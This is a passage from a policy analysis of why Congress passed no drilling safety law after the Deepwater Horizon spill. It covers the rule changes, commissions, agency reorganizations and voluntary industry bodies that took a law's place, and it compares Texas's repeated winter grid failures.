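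The most ambitious bill was the Consolidated Land, Energy and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act, which the House passed by 209 votes to 193 on July 30, two weeks after BP stopped the flow. It would have set federal standards for blowout preventers, well design and cementing, all of which had been at issue at Macondo. CBS News' *One year after BP spill, Congress has yet to act* (2011) reports that companies would also have had to submit plans for a worst-case blowout, and that Interior could not have issued a drilling permit without a review of the well's structural soundness. The bill also removed a cap on oil companies' liability and charged them a new fee on production, which gave opponents more to object to.

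The Senate never voted on it. Republicans said the House bills went too far and would damage oil production and the economy. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, one short of the 60 they needed, and in early August their leaders put off a spill bill of their own for lack of votes. Democrats also disagreed among themselves about liability. Two Democrats from oil states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, began negotiating a compromise in September but had not introduced a bill by the following April.

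Many people on the Gulf Coast depended on both fishing and drilling. The spill had closed fishing grounds, and Interior's six-month suspension of deepwater drilling then threatened jobs on the rigs. The region's politicians therefore had reason to demand both compensation from BP and an early return to drilling. After Republicans won the House in November, the new House's first oil bills were meant to speed up permits and open more of the ocean to drilling.

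BP may also have relieved some of the pressure for a new law by setting up a $20 billion fund for claims, far more than existing law required. The Center for American Progress suggested that legislators saw less reason to change the law if companies would pay anyway. This is plausible but hard to test, since the House passed its bill six weeks after BP agreed to the fund in June.

### The liability cap

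Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company whose offshore well spills oil must pay the full cost of the cleanup. But the act capped its liability for other losses, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP's fund was many times larger:

$20,000 million ÷ $75 million ≈ 267.

Some news reports mistakenly gave the cap as $1 billion, which was the most a federal fund could pay out for a single spill.

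A liability cap can give a company less reason to spend money preventing accidents, because the company expects to pay for only part of the harm. But smaller drillers might be unable to insure themselves against unlimited losses, so abolishing the cap could leave the Gulf to the largest companies. Those companies would not necessarily be safer, since BP was one of them.

The Interior Department can adjust the liability cap for inflation without Congress. It raised the cap to about $134 million in 2014 and about $168 million in 2023. Together, these increases roughly matched inflation between 1990 and 2022, so the cap has barely changed in real terms. The presidential commission on the spill asked Congress to raise the cap significantly, which would require a new statute.

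### Penalty money for the Gulf

Congress did pass one major law because of the spill. The RESTORE Act, which it attached to a transportation package in July 2012, sent 80% of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to the Gulf region. BP later agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties, so the region's share of BP's payment alone was

0.80 × $5.5 billion = $4.4 billion.

Landrieu had sponsored the original bill with two Louisiana Republicans, David Vitter and Steve Scalise. The money came from companies that already owed it, and the act put no new duty on anyone drilling a well. Supporters of offshore drilling could vote for it as easily as critics. The act is a clear example of Birkland's finding that Congress paid for repairs more readily than for prevention after natural disasters.

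### Why Congress acted after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act nearly 17 months later, with no votes against the final text.

| | *Exxon Valdez* | *Deepwater Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before unfinished bills lapsed | About 21 months | About 8 months |
| Main bill's origin | Spill bills that Congress had debated for 14 years | A 2009 bill on energy leasing, with well safety added |
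| Who would bear most of the cost | Tanker owners and oil companies | Drillers, and regions that depended on them |
| Votes on the main bill | 360 to 0 in the House, 99 to 0 in the Senate | 209 to 193 in the House, none in the Senate |

Timing alone may explain much of the difference. The Exxon Valdez spill happened near the start of a two-year Congress, which left time for a slow negotiation. If Congress had taken as long to pass a law after the BP spill, it would have finished in September 2011, eight months after Republicans took control of the House.

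That negotiation also began with familiar proposals. One of the main disputes had been over preemption, and Congress settled it by letting states impose stricter liability than the federal act. Critics have complained that this left the country without a uniform system, according to Isacks's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*. Smaller tanker spills off Rhode Island and California helped keep attention on the issue while Congress worked.

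Party positions had changed by 2010. In 1990 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a law written by a Democratic Congress. In 2010 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, but offshore drilling had become a campaign issue and the parties were fighting over a climate bill. Alaska depended on oil as heavily as Louisiana, but Alaskan wells could keep producing under a rule requiring double hulls on tankers, while new conditions on drilling permits could stop work in the Gulf for months.

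Spills fell after the act, from almost 8 million gallons in 1990 to about 212,000 in 2009, according to federal figures cited by Isacks. The act probably contributed to the decline, though tanker spills had been falling worldwide since the 1970s. It was also designed mainly for tanker accidents, and its double-hull requirement does nothing to control a well.

### Binding rules within six months

A 1953 law, revised by Congress in 1978, already gave Interior broad authority to regulate drilling, so it could act without a new statute. In June 2010 it told operators to have independent engineers check their blowout preventers. In October it issued two rules. One set requirements for blowout preventers and for the cement and steel casing that keep a well sealed. The other required every operator to have a safety management system, a formal program for finding and controlling hazards.

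Officials could move quickly partly because they already had drafts. Interior had first considered mandatory safety management in 2006, and the new rule required companies to follow a previously voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API). The drilling suspension also gave the department leverage. Interior lifted the suspension on October 12, but companies could not resume drilling until they had complied with the new rules and shown that they could contain a blowout. *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020), from Harvard's environmental and energy law program, reports that the containment requirement delayed many of them.

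Interior also broke up its old drilling regulator and gave responsibility for safety to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). A 2013 rule brought in outside auditors and gave workers more say over safety. BSEE's largest reform, the well control rule, came in April 2016, six years after the explosion. Seabed blowout preventers had to have two shear rams by 2021 and be able to center the pipe between the blades by 2023, a requirement that addressed the failure at Macondo almost exactly. The rule also required staff on shore to monitor data from certain wells in real time.

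### How the well control rule changed

President Trump ordered a review of the 2016 rule in April 2017, and BSEE finished weakening it two years later. BSEE said in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) that it had changed or added to 71 of the rule's 342 provisions and contradicted none of the 424 recommendations made after the spill. President Biden ordered another review on his first day in office, which led to a stricter rule in August 2023. After Trump returned to office, BSEE (2025) announced plans to revise the rule again, and it published a proposal in February 2026.

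The requirements for testing blowout preventers and investigating their failures show what these reversals did in practice.

| Requirement | 2016 rule | 2019 rule | 2023 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between pressure tests | 14 days | 21 days, if BSEE approves | Same as 2019 | No change |
| Results of initial tests that no inspector watches | Send to BSEE within 72 hours | Keep on file | Send to BSEE within 72 hours | No change |
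| Deadline to start investigating a failure | None separately | 120 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Latest date to finish the investigation | 120 days after the failure | 240 days | 210 days | 240 days |
| Who receives failure reports | BSEE | BSEE or a body it designates | Both | The designated body, if there is one |

The 2019 rule gave operators 120 days to start an investigation and another 120 to finish it, doubling the 2016 limit. The Biden administration shortened only the first period, to 90 days, so the total fell to 210 days and most of the 2019 extension remained. KSAT's *US tightens some offshore oil rig safety rules that had been loosened* (2023) notes that the administration also kept the longer interval between tests.

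BSEE had practical reasons for the 2019 changes. A crew may be unable to examine a failed part until it can safely raise the blowout preventer from the seabed, and the specialists who analyze such parts are often overseas. In 2023 the bureau decided that most operators could start analyzing failures sooner, and that records, memories and damaged parts deteriorate with time. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither administration presented data showing which deadline prevented more accidents.

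The testing interval involves a similar trade-off. If a fault that only a test can reveal appears at a random moment, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average:

- 14 days ÷ 2 = 7 days
- 21 days ÷ 2 = 10.5 days.

But each test wears the equipment. To qualify for the longer interval between tests, an operator must monitor the equipment continuously with sensors and send BSEE the data every quarter, which may catch some faults earlier. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported that the industry had wanted most of the 2019 changes, but that they were often clarifications or concessions with conditions attached.

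The change in who receives failure reports could matter more than the deadlines. The designated body is a federal statistics bureau that by law must keep companies' reports confidential, even from other agencies. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, but BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022) warned that the regulator might not learn of a dangerous trend until the statistics bureau's annual report. Direct reports could also help the regulator spot companies with unusually many failures.

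BSEE estimates that its February 2026 proposal would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year. If the estimate is right, the existing requirements cost companies almost nothing, so saving that money is a weak reason to give up direct reports.

### What made some provisions last

Public comments in 2018 led BSEE to keep some of the most important requirements. BSEE had proposed letting the two shear rams divide the cutting of different kinds of pipe and cable between them. Commenters objected that if one ram failed, the other might not be able to cut everything, and the final rule still required each ram to cut every kind. BSEE also kept the pipe-centering requirement, which it had proposed removing, but let companies meet it with specially shaped blades instead of a separate device.

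Equipment can outlast the rule that required it. In 2019 BSEE stopped requiring that underwater robots be able to reopen a closed ram, but by 2022 it found that most blowout preventers on the seabed could still do so. A company is unlikely to remove equipment it has already paid for. Reports, inspections and deadlines are easier to undo because a company can stop complying the day the rule changes.

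A rule can also protect people less than its text suggests. The 2016 rule required operators to use outside inspectors from a BSEE-approved list, but BSEE never published one. Operators went on using other independent inspectors, so removing the requirement in 2019 changed little. Officials can also weaken a rule without rewriting it by granting waivers. By 2019, BSEE had reportedly granted about 1,700 waivers from its safety requirements, many of them from the 2016 rule.

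Rewriting a rule takes much longer. The first reversal took about 24 months from the president's order to the final rule, and the second took 31. Environmental groups sued over the 2019 rule, but the courts had not settled the case when the 2023 version appeared. The slow process delays attempts to repair a rule as well as attempts to roll it back. A company planning a well that will operate for decades can expect the requirements to change several times.

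The Trump administration is reconsidering other offshore safeguards. In July 2026 Interior recombined its safety and leasing bureaus. In August it proposed looser requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those for real-time monitoring and for the relief rigs that companies must have available after a blowout. Officials say the changes would add flexibility without reducing protection (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The changes would not by themselves authorize any drilling.

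### Whether drilling became safer

Hagerty wrote in 2014 that work in the Gulf had largely returned to normal without a serious reported safety incident since the spill. That claim depends on what counts as serious, because an explosion on a Gulf production platform had killed three workers in November 2012. Still, no US well has had a blowout on the scale of Macondo since 2010.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, says the industry has drilled about 55,000 wells in federal waters since the 1940s. One of them caused a spill as large as Macondo's. Suppose that the risk was 1 in 55,000 per well and that the reforms did nothing to reduce it. The chance that the next 3,000 wells would all avoid such a spill is

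(1 − 1/55,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Deepwater wells are riskier than average, so the true figure would be lower for them, but a long quiet period would be likely even if the new rules had failed. Smaller losses of well control, which happened five or six times a year before the spill, would be a better measure of whether the rules worked, if adjusted for the number and difficulty of the wells.

The evidence of progress is better for stopping a blowout once it starts. In 2010 BP spent weeks on a containment dome that clogged almost as soon as it reached the seabed. A year later, companies said they had a system that could capture 60,000 barrels a day. By the official estimate, the Macondo well had released an average of about 56,000 a day, so the claimed capacity was barely enough for a similar spill. The head of the drilling regulator conceded that nobody had tested the system in the ocean. In 2012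 the industry lowered a capping device to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water during a government drill. Companies now have equipment that BP lacked, although a planned exercise is easier than a real blowout. GAO still recommends that Interior do more to ensure the industry is prepared for spills.

### The case for relying on rules and standards

API supported the 2019 revision. Its vice president, Erik Milito, said the change "strengthens the rule", according to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule*. API represents the companies that would save money, but its position also has a practical basis. Drilling equipment changes quickly, and a regulator can update a rule when engineers find a better design. If Congress had required a separate device for centering pipe, for example, companies might have needed an amendment to use the improved blades.

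The Biden administration gave this view some support. It reviewed the 2019 rule, found that many provisions helped keep drilling safe, and changed only a few of them. Much of the post-spill system has therefore survived administrations with very different attitudes to oil. The core requirement for two shear rams took effect in 2021 without new legislation.

A statute does not have to lock in technical details, though. Congress could have required two independent ways to cut and seal a well and left the design of the rams to BSEE. It could also have required companies to send failure reports directly to the regulator, so that no administration could end the practice alone. The CLEAR Act would also have left many details to Interior, so passing it would not have prevented every later change.

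Industry standards can also be lax, as API's were before the spill. The 2016 rule adopted ten newer industry standards, which made them enforceable but left companies with a large role in writing the requirements. BSEE's engineers can reject a poor standard if they have the expertise to recognize it and their superiors let them.

Some reforms were beyond Interior's power. The commission asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protections, more time for officials to review exploration plans, and industry fees to pay for regulation and environmental science. Congress had adopted none of these by the tenth anniversary of the spill, according to Harvard EELP.

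## Commissions, reorganized agencies and voluntary industry bodies in place of laws

Congress passed no drilling safety law after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, but within two years the country had a presidential commission's report, a reorganized regulator and a new industry safety center. All three did useful work. The president, the Interior Department and the oil companies could also cite them when people asked what had changed, and a satisfactory answer can make a law seem less urgent.

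### The spill commission

President Obama created the spill commission through *Executive Order 13543* (2010), a month after the explosion. He told its members to find the root causes, suggest changes to laws, rules and industry practice, and report within six months of their first meeting. The commission could request documents but not demand them, and it would disband 60 days after reporting.

Only Congress could give the commission subpoena power. The House voted 420 to 1 to grant it in June 2010, but a fourth attempt to pass the bill in the Senate failed that September, according to International Business Times' *Push to empower Obama's spill panel fails again*. Republicans wanted to add a second commission, with most of its members chosen by congressional leaders. The co-chairs, former Democratic senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under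 a Republican president, said the lack of subpoena power was hurting their work. Their chief counsel still obtained a good deal of evidence through persuasion.

The deadline also caused problems. The commission acknowledged that it had to report while engineers were still examining the blowout preventer. It first met on July 12, so its report was due about a week after that Congress ended. Legislators who wanted to wait for the findings were in effect leaving the decision to a Republican House, as they had after Upper Big Branch. But Senate Democrats were already short of votes for the CLEAR Act in August, so waiting for the commission did not cause the bill to fail.

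The leading recommendations, which ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* lists, had mixed results.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An independent safety agency within Interior | Interior set up a separate safety bureau in 2011, with less independence, and merged it with the leasing bureau in 2026 |
| Rules at least as strict as those of Norway and the United Kingdom | Interior tightened its rules but did not adopt the British system, in which a company must first show that its operation is safe |
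| A much higher liability cap | Interior adjusted the cap for inflation |
| An industry safety institute | The industry created one inside its lobbying organization |
| 80% of water pollution penalties for restoring the Gulf | Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which also lets states spend the money on economic development |

Most commissions have no way to follow up on their advice, but all seven members of the oil spill commission continued as a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action, with foundation money and one employee. In *Assessing Progress* (2012), the group graded those responsible for carrying out the commission's recommendations. The Los Angeles Times reported the first set of grades in *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, and Efstathiou (2013) reported the second in *Panel Report Card*.

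| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | B | B |
| Industry | C+ | B− |
| Congress | D | D+ |

The grades show roughly who followed the commission's advice, but they are a poor measure of safety. The industry's 2012 grade was low because three rigs around the world had leaked in the previous ten months. The group explained in its second report card that the grade rose in 2013 partly because no major spill had followed, but one year without a major spill is weak evidence of safety. Congress's grade improved slightly because of the RESTORE Act, which did nothing to make drilling safer.

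The report cards brought the recommendations back into the news on the anniversary of the explosion. They put little pressure on Congress, perhaps because a D for Congress as a whole did not threaten any one member's seat. Senators Mary Landrieu and Lisa Murkowski said they shared the group's frustration and blamed a few colleagues who would not debate giving coastal states a share of drilling revenue.

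### Splitting the drilling regulator

The Reagan administration created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and enforced safety rules. These jobs conflicted because an inspector who delayed a well also delayed income for the Treasury. Three former directors told the commission that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, Graham said in E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011).

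Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the agency's breakup in May 2010. A separate office took over the royalties that October. A year later the rest split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental review, and BSEE, the safety bureau. The co-chairs thought this did not go far enough, since all the divisions still reported to the same Interior official. According to ENR's *Oil spill panel calls for new federal safety body*, they wanted a safety director with a five- or six-year term, so that a president could not easily replace one who made trouble for the industry.

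A separate bureau gives safety staff their own director and budget, but it doesn't by itself bring them expertise or new legal powers. Oil Spill Commission Action reported early on that inspections in the Gulf had risen by about 15% and improved in quality. But in 2016 congressional auditors at GAO found that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement, and that the bureau still relied on some procedures from before the spill. A 2017 GAO report attributed part of the trouble to a lack of commitment among the bureau's leaders.

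In 2020 Harvard EELP wrote that the reorganization had held. On April 3, 2026, however, Interior announced a plan to recombine BOEM and BSEE, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026) reported that the new Marine Minerals Administration had sold its first lease for seabed mining by November.

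Leasing and safety are therefore no longer handled by separate agencies, although the royalty office remains independent. Its independence matters because the conflict the former directors had complained about was over revenue. Burgum also gave the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, so some separation may survive inside the agency.

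In *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Interior said that two bureaus needed two sets of managers and computer systems, and that staff spent time coordinating between them. It also argued that reviews of the disaster had blamed mistakes by companies rather than the old agency's structure. The spill commission did trace the immediate causes to BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also called for "fundamental reform" of the regulator's structure to protect its political autonomy.

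Senior lawmakers asked for an investigation of the merger (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). People who had investigated the old regulator warned that recombining the bureaus could harm safety (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Moves like this are common in a field with few experts, but they make it harder to convince the public that a regulator is independent.

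Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" as part of the change. Existing rules did carry over to the new agency, but Interior was already separately proposing to loosen the well control rule.

Because Salazar had split the agency by order, Burgum could reunite it the same way, and a later secretary can separate the bureaus again. The former commissioners had urged Congress in both report cards to write the new structure into law. The breakup may also have weakened the case for a statute in 2010, since the widely blamed agency was about to disappear, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any votes.

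### Two industry safety bodies

A voluntary body is an industry organization that sets or checks safety practices but has no legal power to enforce them. The commission's model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident.

*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in 2010. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, meaning it should shut down. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

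INPO could not fine anyone, but poor grades raised a plant's insurance premiums, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. When the utility's response proved inadequate, the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

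The utilities also had a financial reason to watch one another. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. In 2010 the limit was about $112 million per reactor, so the 104 reactors could together owe

104 × $112 million ≈ $11.6 billion.

Oil companies had no such arrangement for spills. They all suffered when the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling, but BP and its partners and contractors paid for the damage.

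In 2011, the oil industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group. The commission had advised against placing such a body there because API had a record of opposing stronger safety rules.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from the industry's lobbyists, but utility executives sit on its board | Part of API |
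| Inspection | Its own teams inspect and grade every site | Outside firms audit companies' safety systems |
| Shared liability | All reactor owners contribute after a very costly accident | Companies responsible for a spill pay for it |
| Regulator | The NRC can close a plant, and INPO reports serious problems to it | Interior can stop drilling and requires the audits |

The Center worked on criteria for certifying the auditors, so part of the industry's lobby helped decide who was qualified to audit the industry. NRDC's *Spill Commissioners Grade America's Ability to Prevent Another Oil Spill* criticized the Center's place within API, and in 2013 the former commissioners still had doubts about its independence and long-term survival.

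Copying INPO would have been difficult. Drilling rigs move around, companies compete on technology they want to keep secret, and executives feared that cooperation could expose them to antitrust lawsuits. But nuclear utilities also had little to do with each other before Three Mile Island. The government also had more leverage over oil companies, because it owns the seabed. The commission pointed out that Interior could have made membership in an independent safety institute a condition of every lease.

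INPO also has flaws as a model. It keeps its grades secret, which may make plant managers more candid but prevents the public from judging the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body that utilities fund can be impartial. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO's founding, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline.

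### Volunteering just enough to avoid a law

Companies may have a selfish reason to accept costly safety measures that no law requires. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett start from the fact that lobbying for a law takes time and money. If companies volunteer enough beforehand, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies campaigning for it. Companies therefore have reason to do just enough to prevent a campaign.

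Suppose, for example, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and that a campaign for it would cost $30 million and be certain to succeed. The campaign is worthwhile if companies do nothing. But if they voluntarily adopt measures worth $70 million to the public, the law would add only $30 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost.

| Invented figures, in millions | Law | Voluntary measures |
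|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public | $100 | $70 |
| Cost of the campaign | $30 | $0 |
| Public's net benefit | $70 | $70 |
| Cost to companies | $80 | $45 |

The public does equally well either way, and companies save $35 million. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that under some conditions, once lobbying costs are counted, self-regulation leaves both the public and companies at least as well off as a law would.

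The example looks worse if a campaign might fail, which is a complication added here to reflect the obstacles in Congress. Let *p* be the chance of success and *v* the value of what companies volunteer, in millions. A campaign is worthwhile only if

*p* × (100 − *v*) > 30.

If a campaign for a law is certain to succeed, companies must volunteer $70 million to prevent it. If the chance of success is 50%, they need to volunteer only $40 million. At 30% they need not volunteer anything, because the expected benefit of the law would not exceed the cost of the campaign. Voluntary measures would therefore be expected to be weakest where there is the least threat of a law.

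Companies can also scale back their promises when public anger after a disaster fades, whereas a law would stay in force. Public anger makes campaigning easier. If it cut the cost of a campaign that was sure to succeed to $10 million, companies would have to volunteer $90 million. Once the cost returned to $30 million, they could cut back to $70 million.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of their theory using data on toxic emissions in US states. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the theory predicts. But those states may also have had stricter regulators or industries that were already becoming cleaner.

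The commission described how electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, and offered instead to manage it under an industry "Action Plan". The EPA held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The EPA issued its first national rules for coal ash in 2015.

### Responsible Care

Each company in an industry would like the others to pay for protecting the industry's reputation, a problem the model leaves out because it treats the industry as a single decision-maker. The chemical industry faced this problem after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian companies launched a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988.

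Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the US Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), comparing factories' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 with the levels expected for their size and industry. Member companies tended to be dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that a program without real penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the expense. The association could expel members for breaking the code but had not done so, and it did not yet require outside audits.

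Results were better for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that participation reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about 69%. Voluntary programs may work better against dangers that companies already want to avoid. An explosion embarrasses the whole industry and is expensive for the plant's owner, while most people never hear about routine emissions.

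Both studies depended on government data. King and Lenox used a public register of toxic emissions that Congress created in 1986 in response to Bhopal. Without that law, outsiders would have had to rely largely on the industry's own account of its progress.

### Plans that reassure without working

Birkland calls hasty reports after disasters "fantasy documents", a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied plans for surviving nuclear war, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident and cleaning up enormous oil spills. Planners had little or no experience of such events, so they treated them as larger versions of familiar ones. A company that can clean up a small spill in a harbor might assume it needs only more boats and barriers for a huge spill at sea. The resulting plan looks precise, and its main effect is to persuade officials and the public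 that somebody has the danger under control. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying, since many believed their own plans.

The spill plans for the Gulf discussed walruses, which do not live there, but BP's skimming estimate was a worse error. The company had told the government that it could skim about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. In the first eleven weeks of the spill, skimmers averaged fewer than 900 barrels a day, according to a Washington Post report that July. Federal officials had not challenged BP's estimate.

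A realistic exercise can show whether such a plan would work. The 2012 drill in which the industry lowered a capping device to the seabed was more informative than another written promise would have been. Commissions, new agencies and safety pledges can also be as empty as fantasy documents when nobody checks whether they work. GAO's audits of BSEE checked the reorganization, but they came years after public attention had moved on.

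### When substitutes help to produce laws

The best argument for all three substitutes is that a government or an industry can set them up while Congress is deadlocked. Salazar announced the breakup of the drilling regulator within a month of the explosion. INPO could pay its inspectors industry salaries, which few public agencies can match. If a law becomes possible later, legislators may also have better evidence and tested standards to work from.

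Laws have followed some of these substitutes. Congress created the September 11 commission by statute and gave it subpoena power. The commission reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had passed a law adopting its central proposal, a single head for the intelligence agencies. The victims' families had campaigned for the change, and the report came out during a presidential election campaign. Responsible Care, a voluntary program, began in the United States in 1988 but did not remove the pressure for a law. In 1990, Congress ordered new rules on preventing chemical accidents and created an independent board to investigate them.

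A commission is more likely to lead to a law when it can compel evidence and reports while its supporters still have the votes to pass one. A voluntary body is more likely to help when it publishes data and a regulator can turn its standards into rules. A substitute is more likely to replace a law when the industry controls all the information about whether the substitute is working, or when a law was already unlikely. Reorganizing an agency mostly delays reform, unless Congress makes the new structure permanent.

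A voluntary measure can take the place of a law and later become a legal requirement. The American Petroleum Institute's 1993 standard for managing offshore safety stayed voluntary for 17 years, until the U.S. Interior Department made it compulsory after the Macondo blowout.

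## Repeated winter failures of the Texas power grid

Winter protection for power plants stayed voluntary in Texas for decades, even after winter blackouts in 1989 and 2011. It became mandatory only after a third blackout, in February 2021, in which hundreds of people died. All three had similar causes, so Texas is a useful test of whether repeated failures eventually force reform.

### A separate grid with two regulators

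The contiguous United States has three main power grids: one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit, runs the Texas grid. Texas has kept it separate largely to avoid federal regulation, so the state can import little power in an emergency. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) puts the limit at slightly more than 1,000 megawatts (MW), when winter demand had reached almost 70,000 MW. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, one megawatt supplies about 250 homes when demand is high.

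The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets in most of the country, but not ERCOT's. Since 2005, however, FERC has been able to approve mandatory reliability standards for power plants, including those in Texas. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes these standards. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica's *Power companies get exactly what they want* therefore slightly overstated the limits on FERC when it reported that the agency could investigate Texas outages but could not mandate reforms. But in February 2021 no mandatory NERC standard required plants to protect themselves against cold.

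In Texas, the Public Utility Commission (PUC) oversees electricity, while the Railroad Commission, despite its name, regulates oil and gas. Natural gas is the state's main fuel for generating power, and many gas wells and pipelines need electricity to run, so neither regulator can secure the whole supply chain from gas to electricity alone.

The Texas market pays power companies mainly for the energy they deliver, not for keeping plants ready. During the 2021 blackouts the wholesale price rose from an average of about $35 per megawatt-hour to the legal maximum of $9,000. Before fuel costs, a 500 MW plant that ran for 72 hours would have earned

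- 500 × 72 × $9,000 = $324 million at the maximum price
- 500 × 72 × $35 = $1.26 million at the average price.

A power plant owner who pays for winter protection can make very large profits if other plants fail in a freeze, but little if they all keep running. Most of the benefit of preventing a shortage goes to customers and other businesses. Severe freezes may also be ten or twenty years apart, so owners are tempted to put off buying heaters and insulation.

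### The blackouts of 1989, 2011 and 2021

*The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021), a University of Texas study that the PUC partly funded, compares the three events.

| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7°F in Houston, colder than in 2021 | Cold and windy, but milder than the other two | Lows similar to 1989 in Austin and Dallas |
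| Capacity offline | About 13,000 MW, perhaps not all at once | About 27,200 MW, including 12,413 MW of planned outages | About 52,000 MW, including planned outages |
| Largest ordered cuts | 1,710 MW, about 4% of peak demand | About 4,900 MW, or 8% | 20,000 MW, or 26% |
| Customers cut off | Not counted | 3.2 million | About 4.5 million |
| Main causes | Frozen equipment and gas shortages | Frozen equipment, with gas shortages a lesser factor | Frozen equipment and gas shortages |
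| Recommendations | Repairs and better winter preparation at plants | Insulation, wind breaks and heaters at plants and gas facilities | Mandatory freeze protection for plants, and more reliable gas supplies |
| What became binding | No winter protection rule | Plants had to report on their preparations | State rules for plants and some gas facilities, and federal rules for plants |

In 2021 the whole grid nearly collapsed. When supply falls short of demand, a grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz, and if it stays low for too long, plants shut down to protect their equipment. Early on February 15, ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to raise the frequency before about 17,000 MW of plants shut down. They did so by ordering utilities to cut off customers. The cuts lasted nearly three days. Utilities were supposed to rotate them among customers, but some homes had no power for as long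 as four days.

The number of deaths is disputed. FERC and NERC cited at least 210, most of them connected to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning as they tried to keep warm, and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives a later count of 246. In 2021 BuzzFeed News compared deaths that week with the number normally expected and estimated that about 700 people had died because of the storm. This estimate would include deaths that official counts can miss, such as a heart attack in a freezing house that nobody connects to the storm, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

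Investigators were much more certain about the equipment. Across Texas and neighboring states, FERC (2021) attributed 44.2% of the generator failures to freezing and 31.4% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults that became more common as temperatures fell. In 81% of the freeze-related failures, the air was warmer than the temperature the unit was supposed to withstand, so owners' ratings did not reliably predict whether a plant would run.

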